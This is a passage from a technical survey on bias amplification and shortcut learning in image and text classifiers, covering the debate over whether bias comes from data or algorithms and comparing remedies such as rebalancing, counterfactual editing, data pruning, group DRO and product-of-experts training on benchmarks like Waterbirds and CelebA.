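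Amplification does not measure how much a model relies on the background, however. A model that used only the bird's body would answer "waterbird" for 86% of the pictures over water, giving an amplification of −0.09. A model that used only the background, answering "waterbird" at random for 95% of the pictures over water and 5% of those over land, would have an amplification of exactly zero. Wang and Russakovsky give a similar warning about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, yet its false alarm rate differed greatly between two racial groups.

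The step from scores to decisions also explains much of the amplification originally found on COCO. The model labeled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the decision threshold to make the shares match, amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which constrains the predictions to keep roughly the gender ratios of the training data, had reduced it only to 0.021. Removing the amplification therefore required no change to the data or the trained network. Amplification scores also vary considerably between training runs with equal accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. Measures for other tasks have problems too. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that one measure for image captions can give inconsistent results depending on which program encodes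 the sentences.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created the skew themselves to see what else affects amplification. They divided the categories of an image collection into two classes and inverted a chosen share of the pictures in each. Networks consistently amplified the association between inversion and class when the two were partly related, but they showed no amplification when the two were unrelated.

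How much the networks amplified the association between inversion and class depended on their capacity and training. With the same data, networks of intermediate capacity amplified it least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks depend on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can use it along with the object to become more confident. The weight decay that minimized amplification was nearly three times the value that maximized accuracy. Early in training, networks amplified the association heavily if inversion was easier to recognize than the class, and dampened it if the class was easier.

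### Balanced data and compressed models

A defender of the data-only view can accept all this and still rely on the second premise. Hall and colleagues found no amplification without a skew in the data, so perfectly balanced data should still prevent model bias.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced their data by discarding pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. They then trained a second classifier to guess a person's gender from the first model's outputs, where chance is 50%. On COCO, its accuracy fell from 70.5% before balancing to 63.2% after. For a baseline, they had a classifier guess gender from the true labels, with enough random errors added to make the labels as inaccurate as the model. Guesses from the model's outputs were more accurate than this baseline by 9.9 percentage points before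 balancing and 10.4 after. On imSitu, the gap went from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

They suspect that the balanced pictures were still skewed in ways nobody had labeled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men, a model can associate children with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women. If they are right, the second premise can still be true, but balancing the labeled attributes is not enough to satisfy it.

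The comparison is also uneven because the second classifier used the model's detailed numerical scores, while the baseline used yes-or-no labels. Scores can contain traces of gender that don't affect any decision, so part of the excess may not be amplification in Zhao and colleagues' sense. Balancing also reduced the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, which made the model less accurate.

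Other counterexamples depend on what counts as a skew. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent give weakly predictive features too much weight when examples are scarce. If more of those features point to one class than to the other, the model predicts that class too often, even when the two classes are equally common in the data and only the features are skewed.

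*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under two separate models, each trained and tested on one group. If the shared model's gap is larger, sharing a model has amplified the difference. The paper shows mathematically that this can happen in linear regression with a penalty on large weights, even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation. The number of parameters and the strength of the penalty affect whether it does. The groups still differ in other ways, such as how widely their features vary, so the result does not show that bias can arise from identical groups. But equalizing the number of examples, as LeCun recommended, would not remove the amplification.

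In 2021, Sara Hooker argued against the data-only view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, quotes her central point, that choices such as the architecture, the loss and the optimizer "express a preference for final model behavior". Researchers already accept that these choices affect accuracy on a test set.

Hooker's earlier experiments on compression support the point. Engineers compress a network to fit it on a phone or make it run faster, either by removing many of its weights (pruning) or by storing them with less precision (quantization). *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a small subset of images. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker,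 Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that pruning disproportionately harmed performance on underrepresented features. Compression doesn't change the training data, so the data cannot explain the difference between the original and compressed networks.

This refutes the idea that the data alone determine whom the errors harm. It does not refute the second premise, because the affected features were already rare in the data, and more examples of them might have prevented the harm.

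The second premise may well be true if "no skew" means that no property of the input, labeled or not, distinguishes the groups in any way that matters to the learner. But nobody has such a dataset, so it no longer follows that engineers should look for their remedy in the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker argues that repairing the data requires knowing in advance which sensitive attributes cause harm and having complete, reliable labels for them. Even then, a model may infer the attribute from something else, as it could with the children in the cooking scenes. An engineer who cannot meet those conditions may do better by changing a threshold, a penalty or the degree of compression.

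### Texture and shape

Networks trained on ImageNet are the hardest case for both sides. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it only 22% of the time.

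They then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category, and trained the same architecture on the result. The network now chose the shape 81% of the time. This tested the idea behind LeCun's Senegal experiment, and as he would have predicted, changing the data changed the network's preference even though the architecture stayed the same.

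In ordinary photographs, shape and texture both indicate the category. When two cues predict the label about equally well, a network's inductive bias determines which one it uses. Repainting the pictures removed one of these cues, so its effect doesn't show that the original data had caused the network's preference.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that changing the training objective or the architecture had small effects, and the networks still mostly chose texture. Data augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training, had a much larger effect. Networks chose shape most of the time when the researchers cropped the pictures less severely and added colour distortion, noise and blur. A small crop can cut off an animal's outline while leaving much of its fur, so severe cropping makes texture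 the more dependable cue.

They concluded that the difference between people and networks may lie mainly in the data they see. That is a fair reading, but augmentation could count as part of the data or part of the training procedure. The engineer chooses the cropping along with the learning rate, and the photographs on the disk stay the same. The procedure caused the preference for texture if "data" means the stored photographs, but the data caused it if the word means the images that reach the network. People using either definition would predict the same results from the same change.

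Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture preference itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A picture whose shape and texture conflict shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the drop in performance. By this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the whole figure. Newer architectures and training methods reduced that dependence considerably. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

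Repainting and augmentation do change how networks classify conflict pictures. But the broader claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture is unsupported, because it relied on a test that cannot measure reliance on each cue separately.

### Where bias arises and who is responsible

Part of the 2020 dispute was about who is responsible for bias. LeCun wrote that avoiding bias was more a job for engineers than for researchers, because a deployed product does more damage than an academic paper. Isbell objected that blaming the data shifts responsibility away from the algorithm's designer.

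Stinson argues that the question of where bias arises in a system is independent of whether anyone acted recklessly, negligently or responsibly. The bias could arise in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model or its use. Finding bias in a dataset does not show whether the people who gathered it were careless, and programmers with good intentions can still produce a biased model.

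One of Stinson's examples involves no machine learning. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for school to start. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay. The bias arose from using alphabetical order to allocate too few teachers. Whether the boards should have foreseen the result is less clear.

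Britain's 2020 exam results are a case where the model was at fault. Officials cancelled the final exams because of the pandemic and used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The model relied so heavily on each school's past results that no pupil could receive the top grade at a school that had never produced one. Stinson considers those past results less biased than the teachers' grades, and blames how the model applied them to individual pupils.

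The same distinction applies to PULSE. Even if the bias had come entirely from the photographs, researchers chose both those photographs and the test. Menon and colleagues first evaluated PULSE on CelebA HQ, the accepted benchmark for the task, in which almost 90% of the faces are White. They acknowledge that with such a benchmark, problems of this kind can go unnoticed across the whole field.

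## Removing a shortcut by changing the data

Changing the data can weaken a shortcut whether the data or the learning procedure produced it. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach requires no control over the training procedure. It therefore suits an engineer who pays another company to train the model. The methods differ mainly in what the engineer must know beforehand. Some require the value of the cue in every training example, while others need it only in a small validation split or not at all.

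### Collecting examples that break the association

The most direct remedy is to photograph more waterbirds on land and more landbirds over water. In the dataset of 1,000 photographs, adding 480 of each would bring all four groups to 490, and the background would then contain no information about the label. Adding only 100 of each also helps, because the odds ratio falls from 2,401 to about 20 and a network that relies on the background must memorize 220 exceptions instead of 20.

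To balance a cue, the collector has to know what it is and find the rare examples. Balancing one cue also leaves the others unchanged. This is probably why, after Wang and colleagues trained a model on gender-balanced COCO pictures, they could still guess gender from its outputs more accurately than its error rate would explain. Balancing less strictly gave nearly the same result.

They added adversarial training, which penalizes the network if a second network can predict gender from its activations. This reduced the excess from 10.4 points to 2.5 on the balanced data and from 9.9 points to 4.6 on the original data. The model trained on the original data recognized objects much better, with a mean average precision of 56.4% against 43.7% for the one trained on balanced data. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new objective. Balancing lowered precision largely because it involved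 discarding pictures, and collecting new ones instead would avoid this.

### Subsampling and reweighting

An engineer who cannot collect more data can subsample the existing examples, keeping the same number from each group and discarding the rest. The smallest groups in the bird dataset have ten photographs each, so subsampling leaves 40 of the 1,000. The background no longer predicts the label, but 40 photographs are very few for learning what a waterbird looks like.

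Reweighting keeps every photograph and multiplies its loss by

(number of examples) / (number of groups × size of the example's group).

A photograph in a minority group gets a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 10) = 25, and one in a common group gets 1,000 / (4 × 490), or about 0.51. Each group then contributes equally to the average loss. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the background-only model's average loss rises from 0.02 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

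This works if the model can rely on only the background or the bird, but a flexible network can still use the background and memorize the 20 exceptions. Drawing rare examples more often has the same weakness, because the network repeatedly trains on the same ten pictures. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) note in *SAGE* that such repetition encourages overfitting. Stopping training early can prevent the memorization, but deciding when to stop requires group labels in the validation split.

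Both methods also need a group label for every training example. Jain and colleagues compared them on four tasks, with these worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Label | Cue | ERM | Subsampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Age | Sex | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Sex | 45.9 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 57.9 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
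| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 |

Both methods helped greatly on the three image tasks and hardly at all on MultiNLI, and neither was consistently better than the other. The size of the gains is less certain because it depends on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training (ERM). *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) reports 74.8% for ERM on Waterbirds, 17 points above the figure in the table. Against that baseline, subsampling would gain 11 points instead of 28.

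Schwartz and Stanovsky object that thorough balancing would leave a model nothing to learn. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to remove every misleading pattern from a language dataset, but it matters less to an engineer removing one known cue that clearly doesn't belong to the task. For example, balancing waterbirds and landbirds across backgrounds leaves beaks, feet and feathers as informative as before.

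### Editing examples

Counterfactual augmentation, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced in 2020, creates the missing examples by editing existing ones. Workers change a text just enough to make a different label correct, and the engineer trains the model on both versions. The edits change the core feature and leave the cues alone, which is the reverse of the counterfactual edits that test for reliance.

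In the bird example, an editor would replace each waterbird with a landbird and vice versa, leaving the background unchanged. The 490 pictures of waterbirds over water would yield 490 of landbirds over water, and the other groups would change in the same way. The 2,000 original and edited pictures would then include 500 from each group. The editor only needs to know what makes a bird a waterbird, so the method can remove an association that nobody has noticed.

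That argument assumes that the edits cover all of the core feature. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) showed that a model can learn to ignore the parts left unedited. If every editor changed only the bird's feet, for example, beaks would appear equally often with both labels, and the model would learn to ignore beaks just as it ignores backgrounds. Joshi and He also proved for a linear model that editing too small a part of the core feature can give a larger error than no augmentation.

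They then sorted edits of SNLI sentence pairs by type, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 pairs with one type of edit, and compared it with the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on pairs edited by changing a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%.

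The edits also strengthened an existing association between negation words and contradiction, because workers often turned a sentence into a contradiction by negating it. Joshi and He tested the models on pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. On artificial pairs, accuracy was 57.5% without augmentation and 49.6% with it. On pairs from MultiNLI, accuracy was 63.3% without augmentation and 55.7% with it.

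Even where augmentation helps, ordinary data may help as much. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over a similar amount of new, unedited data. In Joshi and He's experiments, edited SNLI pairs generalized better to MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. BERT gained half a point from the edited pairs, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, lost almost four.

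More varied edits can help. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely instead of making the smallest possible change. Training on these rewrites worked better than training on the workers' edits for most test sets from other sources, but the workers' edits still worked better for tests that people had written in the same way. The evidence against editing therefore applies mainly to small, repetitive edits.

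For images, changing the cue is usually easier than changing the core feature. An engineer can put the same waterbird in front of a forest, keep its label, and train the network to give the same answer. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 94.0% this way. But Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so its backgrounds can be swapped exactly. When a generative model made the edits, accuracy reached only 80.0%. On CelebA, where the edits were supposed to change a person's apparent sex but not their hair colour, they didn't improve on ERM.

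The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but they often failed to change the cue. Across the bird and car datasets in Alavi's tests, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. An edit that changes the bird but keeps the old label is more dangerous. Alavi replaced the backgrounds in a version of Waterbirds that had a watermark as a second cue, and deliberately made 5% of the edits faulty in this way. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. An engineer who automates the editing therefore has to check a sample by hand.

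### Generating examples for rare groups

A generator can also make entirely new pictures, which avoids repeating the same ten photographs. If the engineer knows the cue, a text prompt such as "a duck in a forest" may be enough. *SAGE* is meant for cases where nobody has labeled the cue, and works in four steps:

1. Divide the images of each class into clusters that look alike to CLIP, in the hope that the clusters follow the cue.
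2. Fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion, giving each cluster its own artificial word in the prompt.
3. Generate as many images as the original dataset contains, mostly for rare clusters, and train a classifier on the original and generated images together.
4. Generate a second set with equal numbers for each group of similar clusters, and retrain only the classifier's last layer on it.

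Luo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, up to 7.7 points better than the best earlier methods that need no group labels. Their method uses generated training images and also corrects the finished model, so the images account for only part of the improvement.

It is also unclear how well the clusters match the rare groups. Luo and colleagues report a cluster purity of 93.7% on Waterbirds. If purity means the share of a cluster's images that have its most common background, random clusters would score about as well, because about 95% of each kind of bird in that dataset already share a background. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect pose or lighting instead of the cue, but argue that this extra variety does no harm.

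Other methods use more information. Luo and colleagues describe Clustered DreamBooth, which divides each known group into clusters and fine-tunes a generator for each cluster. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) shows faces generated by this method beside faces from plain Stable Diffusion and from two simpler ways of fine-tuning it.

Generated pictures can introduce a new cue, their artificial look. Suppose an engineer adds 480 generated pictures to each of the two minority groups. A network could follow the background in real photographs and predict the opposite class from the background in generated ones. It would be right on 1,940 of the 1,960 training pictures, but on new photographs it would behave exactly like the old shortcut model. Fake to Real, another method that Luo and colleagues describe, trains first on a balanced set of generated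 pictures and only then on real ones. The artificial look is equally common in every group of the first set, so it cannot help the network in this way. Generated text has a similar problem because sentences written by language models contain signs that they were generated.

### Filtering and pruning

Subsampling discards majority examples at random. Other methods try to find the particular examples that cause the shortcut.

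Adversarial filtering removes examples that are too easy. The engineer trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, uses them to predict the labels of the rest, and discards the examples they most often get right. AFLite, a well-known version, was meant to find and remove any shortcut without anyone having to name it. But an example can be easy because of the cue or because of the core feature, and the filter can't tell which. It can also remove too much. In the bird dataset, a simple classifier based on the background gets 980 photographs right. Removing all of them would leave only the 20 exceptions, in which every bird pictured against water is a landbird.

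Jain and colleagues' method, D3M, asks instead how each training example affects the groups where the model does badly. It first estimates how much including training example i raises or lowers the model's margin on each validation example, and averages these effects within each group g to get τ(g, i). The score of the training example is then a weighted average over the groups:

A(i) = Σ w(g) × τ(g, i), with w(g) = e^(loss of g) / Σ e^(loss of each group).

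D3M gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. If one group has a loss of 2 and three others have a loss of 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.69 and the others get 0.10 each. A training example that lowers the margin by 0.01 in the first group and raises it by 0.01 in the other three gets a score of about −0.004. D3M removes every example with a negative score, and the engineer trains a new model on the rest.

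D3M requires group labels only in the validation split. In a task that involved telling young faces from old ones in CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. Reweighting improved accuracy as much but needs group labels for all the training data. D3M removed about 10,000 of the 50,000 pictures, while equalizing the groups would have required removing 30,000. Its drawback is the computation it needs, since Jain and colleagues trained 100 models, each on half of the data, to estimate the effects.

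Many of the worst-scoring pictures were mislabeled, so some of the gain probably came from removing errors rather than from weakening the association between age and sex. A second version, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels. It looks for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data and treats them as a group. It did nearly as well, with 81.0% on Waterbirds and 75.0% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, however, the researchers picked the grouping that separated sentences with and without negation, which required already knowing the cue.

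Mulchandani and Kim found that a cue does the most harm when it appears in training examples whose core feature is hard to recognize. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. At test time they drew the same line through images of another class. The network assigned almost all of these test images to the wrong class when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, and almost none when they were the easiest. This makes sense because the line lowers the loss very little on an image the network can already classify.

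If the cue is weak, the engineer can remove the hardest examples of each class without knowing which ones contain the cue. Mulchandani and Kim tried this on a classifier trained to tell men from women, using training data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Accuracy on women with glasses improved considerably.

The same rule would work badly on the bird photographs. When the cue is strong, the hardest examples are those where it doesn't help, which here are the 20 exceptions. Removing the hardest 2% of the photographs could therefore leave a perfect association between background and label. For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim instead use group labels and remove the hardest examples only from the majority groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. An engineer needs to know whether the cue is weak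 or strong to choose the right rule.

Engineers often prune data to save computing time, which carries the same risk. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. A likely reason, given in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, is that common scores of an example's importance depend largely on the cue. That paper proposes scoring the difficulty of the cue and of the core feature separately, and reports good results with as little as 10% of the data.

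Removing examples also doesn't help once a model has learned from them, unless the engineer trains a new model. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by deleting every example containing a cue and continuing training for as many passes as the original training. The network relied on the cue about as much as before.

### More than one shortcut

Most of these tests involve a single cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied several at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background, such as an alley or a forest road, matches the car in 95% of the training images. The second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the car in 95% of them, independently of the background.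 Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, and both mislead in 0.25%.

The researchers compared accuracy on a test set weighted to match the training data with accuracy on images where one or both cues are misleading. The table gives the difference in percentage points and the approximate share of images that subsampling keeps, calculated from the group sizes.

| Training | Images kept | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
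|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100% | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling by background | 10% | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling by object | 10% | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling by both | 1% | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the data by background removed the background's effect but more than tripled the loss of accuracy when the object was misleading. Balancing by object nearly quadrupled the loss when the background was misleading. Balancing by both solved the problem but greatly reduced accuracy, presumably because so few images were left.

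Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do. To test whether models relied on the watermark, they added a similar one to every validation picture, creating ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Accuracy on cartons, however, rose by an average of 26.7 points. Even CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark. It may have learned the shortcut from its web training data, since Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a large dataset of that kind.

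They report that suppressing one cue strengthened others on ImageNet too. For example, repainting pictures to remove texture cues increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 points to 36. This is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so six points is three cartons. The overall drop on ImageNet-W grew by just half a point. The case for amplification therefore depends mainly on UrbanCars, where the effects are far larger.

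Alavi's theory explains how it can happen. In a linear model, each feature adds to the score when it points to the right label and subtracts from it when it points to the wrong one. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. When only the object points to the wrong label, the score is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. Once training removes the background's influence, the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong.

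The object's weight is 2.5 in both cases, but the model's reliance on the object, measured by its effect on the output, has grown because the background no longer compensates when the object is misleading. Changing the object from helpful to misleading used to lower the probability of the right answer from 99.9% to 92.4%, and now lowers it from 98.9% to 37.8%.

By the same arithmetic, removing one cue still helps in the worst case, where both cues mislead, because it raises the score from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as edits cover more cues, and that edits need only cover enough cues for the core feature to outweigh the sum of those that remain. This partly answers Schwartz and Stanovsky, since a classifier can be right in every group without a perfectly balanced dataset.

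Experiments with deep networks mostly agree. On Waterbirds with an added watermark, replacing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, Alavi gave a network eight cues and covered four. Accuracy fell by 42 points on average in groups where only uncovered cues were misleading.

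Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which alters each known cue in a separate copy of the data and trains a separate last layer on each copy. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this kept accuracy at 96.7% and reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no group labels for the training images, but someone has to name every cue and find a way to alter it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that passing a test for known shortcuts does not establish that a model uses the core feature, because the model may have switched to a cue that nobody has thought to test.

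## Removing a shortcut by changing the training objective or the architecture

An engineer can also leave the data unchanged and change the learning procedure. One option is to replace the objective, because ERM minimizes the average loss, which a shortcut can lower almost as much as the core feature can. Losses that control the margin use no information about the cue, while most other alternatives use some. The other option is to change the architecture so that the cue cannot influence the decision or is routed through a separate path.

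### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, the benchmark researchers most often use to compare these methods. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

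The training set has 4,795 images. Waterbirds over land are the smallest group, with 56. Given the 95% rule, there are about 1,060 waterbirds over water, 180 landbirds over water and 3,500 landbirds over land. The labels are also unbalanced, since fewer than a quarter of the birds are waterbirds.

In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears over water and half over land. This balance provides enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. It also makes tuning easier than in practice, where an engineer would usually split off part of the skewed training data. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for worst-group accuracy would then be harder and noisier.

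### Minimizing the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of the worst group. Training looks for the parameters w that minimize

max [ E₁(w), E₂(w), … , Eₘ(w) ],

where E₁(w) is the average loss in the first of m groups. To do this, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and alternates between two steps:

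1. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose each of the four weights starts at 0.25 and η is 0.5. The loss is 2 for waterbirds over land, 1 for landbirds over water, and 0.1 for each of the two common groups. The multipliers are 2.72, 1.65, 1.05 and 1.05, so the new weights are 0.42, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.16. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would raise the first weight to 0.60. Once the network improves on waterbirds over land, their loss falls and the weight shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss, whereas ordinary reweighting keeps its weights fixed. In practice, the algorithm works on small batches, and training takes less than 5% longer than ERM.

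Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting when a network can memorize its training data. The training loss then approaches zero for every group, leaving almost nothing to minimize. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues either put a very strong penalty on large weights or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
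|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The strong penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the usual one. A network trained with it can no longer fit every example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. ERM's accuracy on the rare group was only 35.7% even on the training images, while group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst training group. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO without strong regularization as no better than ERM, which is true on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where it was 17 points ahead.

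Small groups are also easier to memorize, so their training loss understates their test loss. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.03 for the largest group. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

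Group DRO needs a label for the cue on every training example, although the labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still about twice what ERM achieved.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes in place of group labels. They train an ordinary network for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. Then they train a new network on data in which each of those examples appears many times. The method relies on stopping the first network's training early, when it has often learned the shortcut but not yet memorized the exceptions.

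Training twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI. Group DRO, which used a full set of group labels, reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the same datasets. Training twice adds a second training run and two more settings to tune. It also lowers average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds.

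The mistakes are a rough substitute for the minority groups. On Waterbirds they included 49 of the 56 waterbirds over land, but these made up only 19% of the mistakes. The published figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds over water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed them because waterbirds are rare. When they left these images out of the repeated set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of the gain came from correcting the label imbalance.

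The method also needs some group labels to tune its settings, which Liu and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the figures for ERM tuned with group labels. But the labeled set can be small. With only 119 validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9%, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many.

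### Training alongside a biased partner

Training twice depends on finding exceptions to emphasize. Product-of-experts training instead reduces the benefit of learning the cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately biased partner that receives only the cue, such as the number of words two sentences share. They freeze this partner and train the main model together with it. For each class c, they multiply the two probabilities,

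combined(c) ∝ main(c) × partner(c),

rescale the products to add up to 1, and compute the loss from the result. After training they discard the partner.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the partner gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. While the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction equals the partner's. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is only 0.22, so the main model can reduce it only slightly by learning to associate "never" with contradiction. If the correct label is neutral, the loss is 2.30, and the main model can reduce it only by using other evidence in the sentences.

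The product is the correct way to combine the evidence if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and if the classes are equally common. Clark and colleagues tested a case where the independence condition fails. They added a token to MultiNLI that usually indicated the label, and a second token that showed when the first was unreliable. The partner did not receive the second token. In the unreliable cases, the main model learned to cancel out the partner's prediction. On new data, it gave the indicated class a probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

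They therefore let the main model learn, for each input, how much weight to give the partner. The main model can set this weight to zero and learn the cue itself, so they add a penalty to discourage that. On VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures in which the typical answers differ between training and testing, accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the plain product, 48.7% with the learned weight and 52.1% with the penalty as well. The last figure is probably optimistic because they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set. Removing a cue can also lower scores where the cue is useful. On a reading-comprehension task, the best version raised the score on misleading passages from 42.5 to 51.8 but lowered it on ordinary ones from 80.6 to 75.9.

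This approach needs no group labels, but someone has to understand the cue well enough to build a model that uses only that cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this requirement by using a weak model with ordinary training as the partner. The method works only if the weak model learns the cue and not the core feature.

### Looking for associations that stay the same

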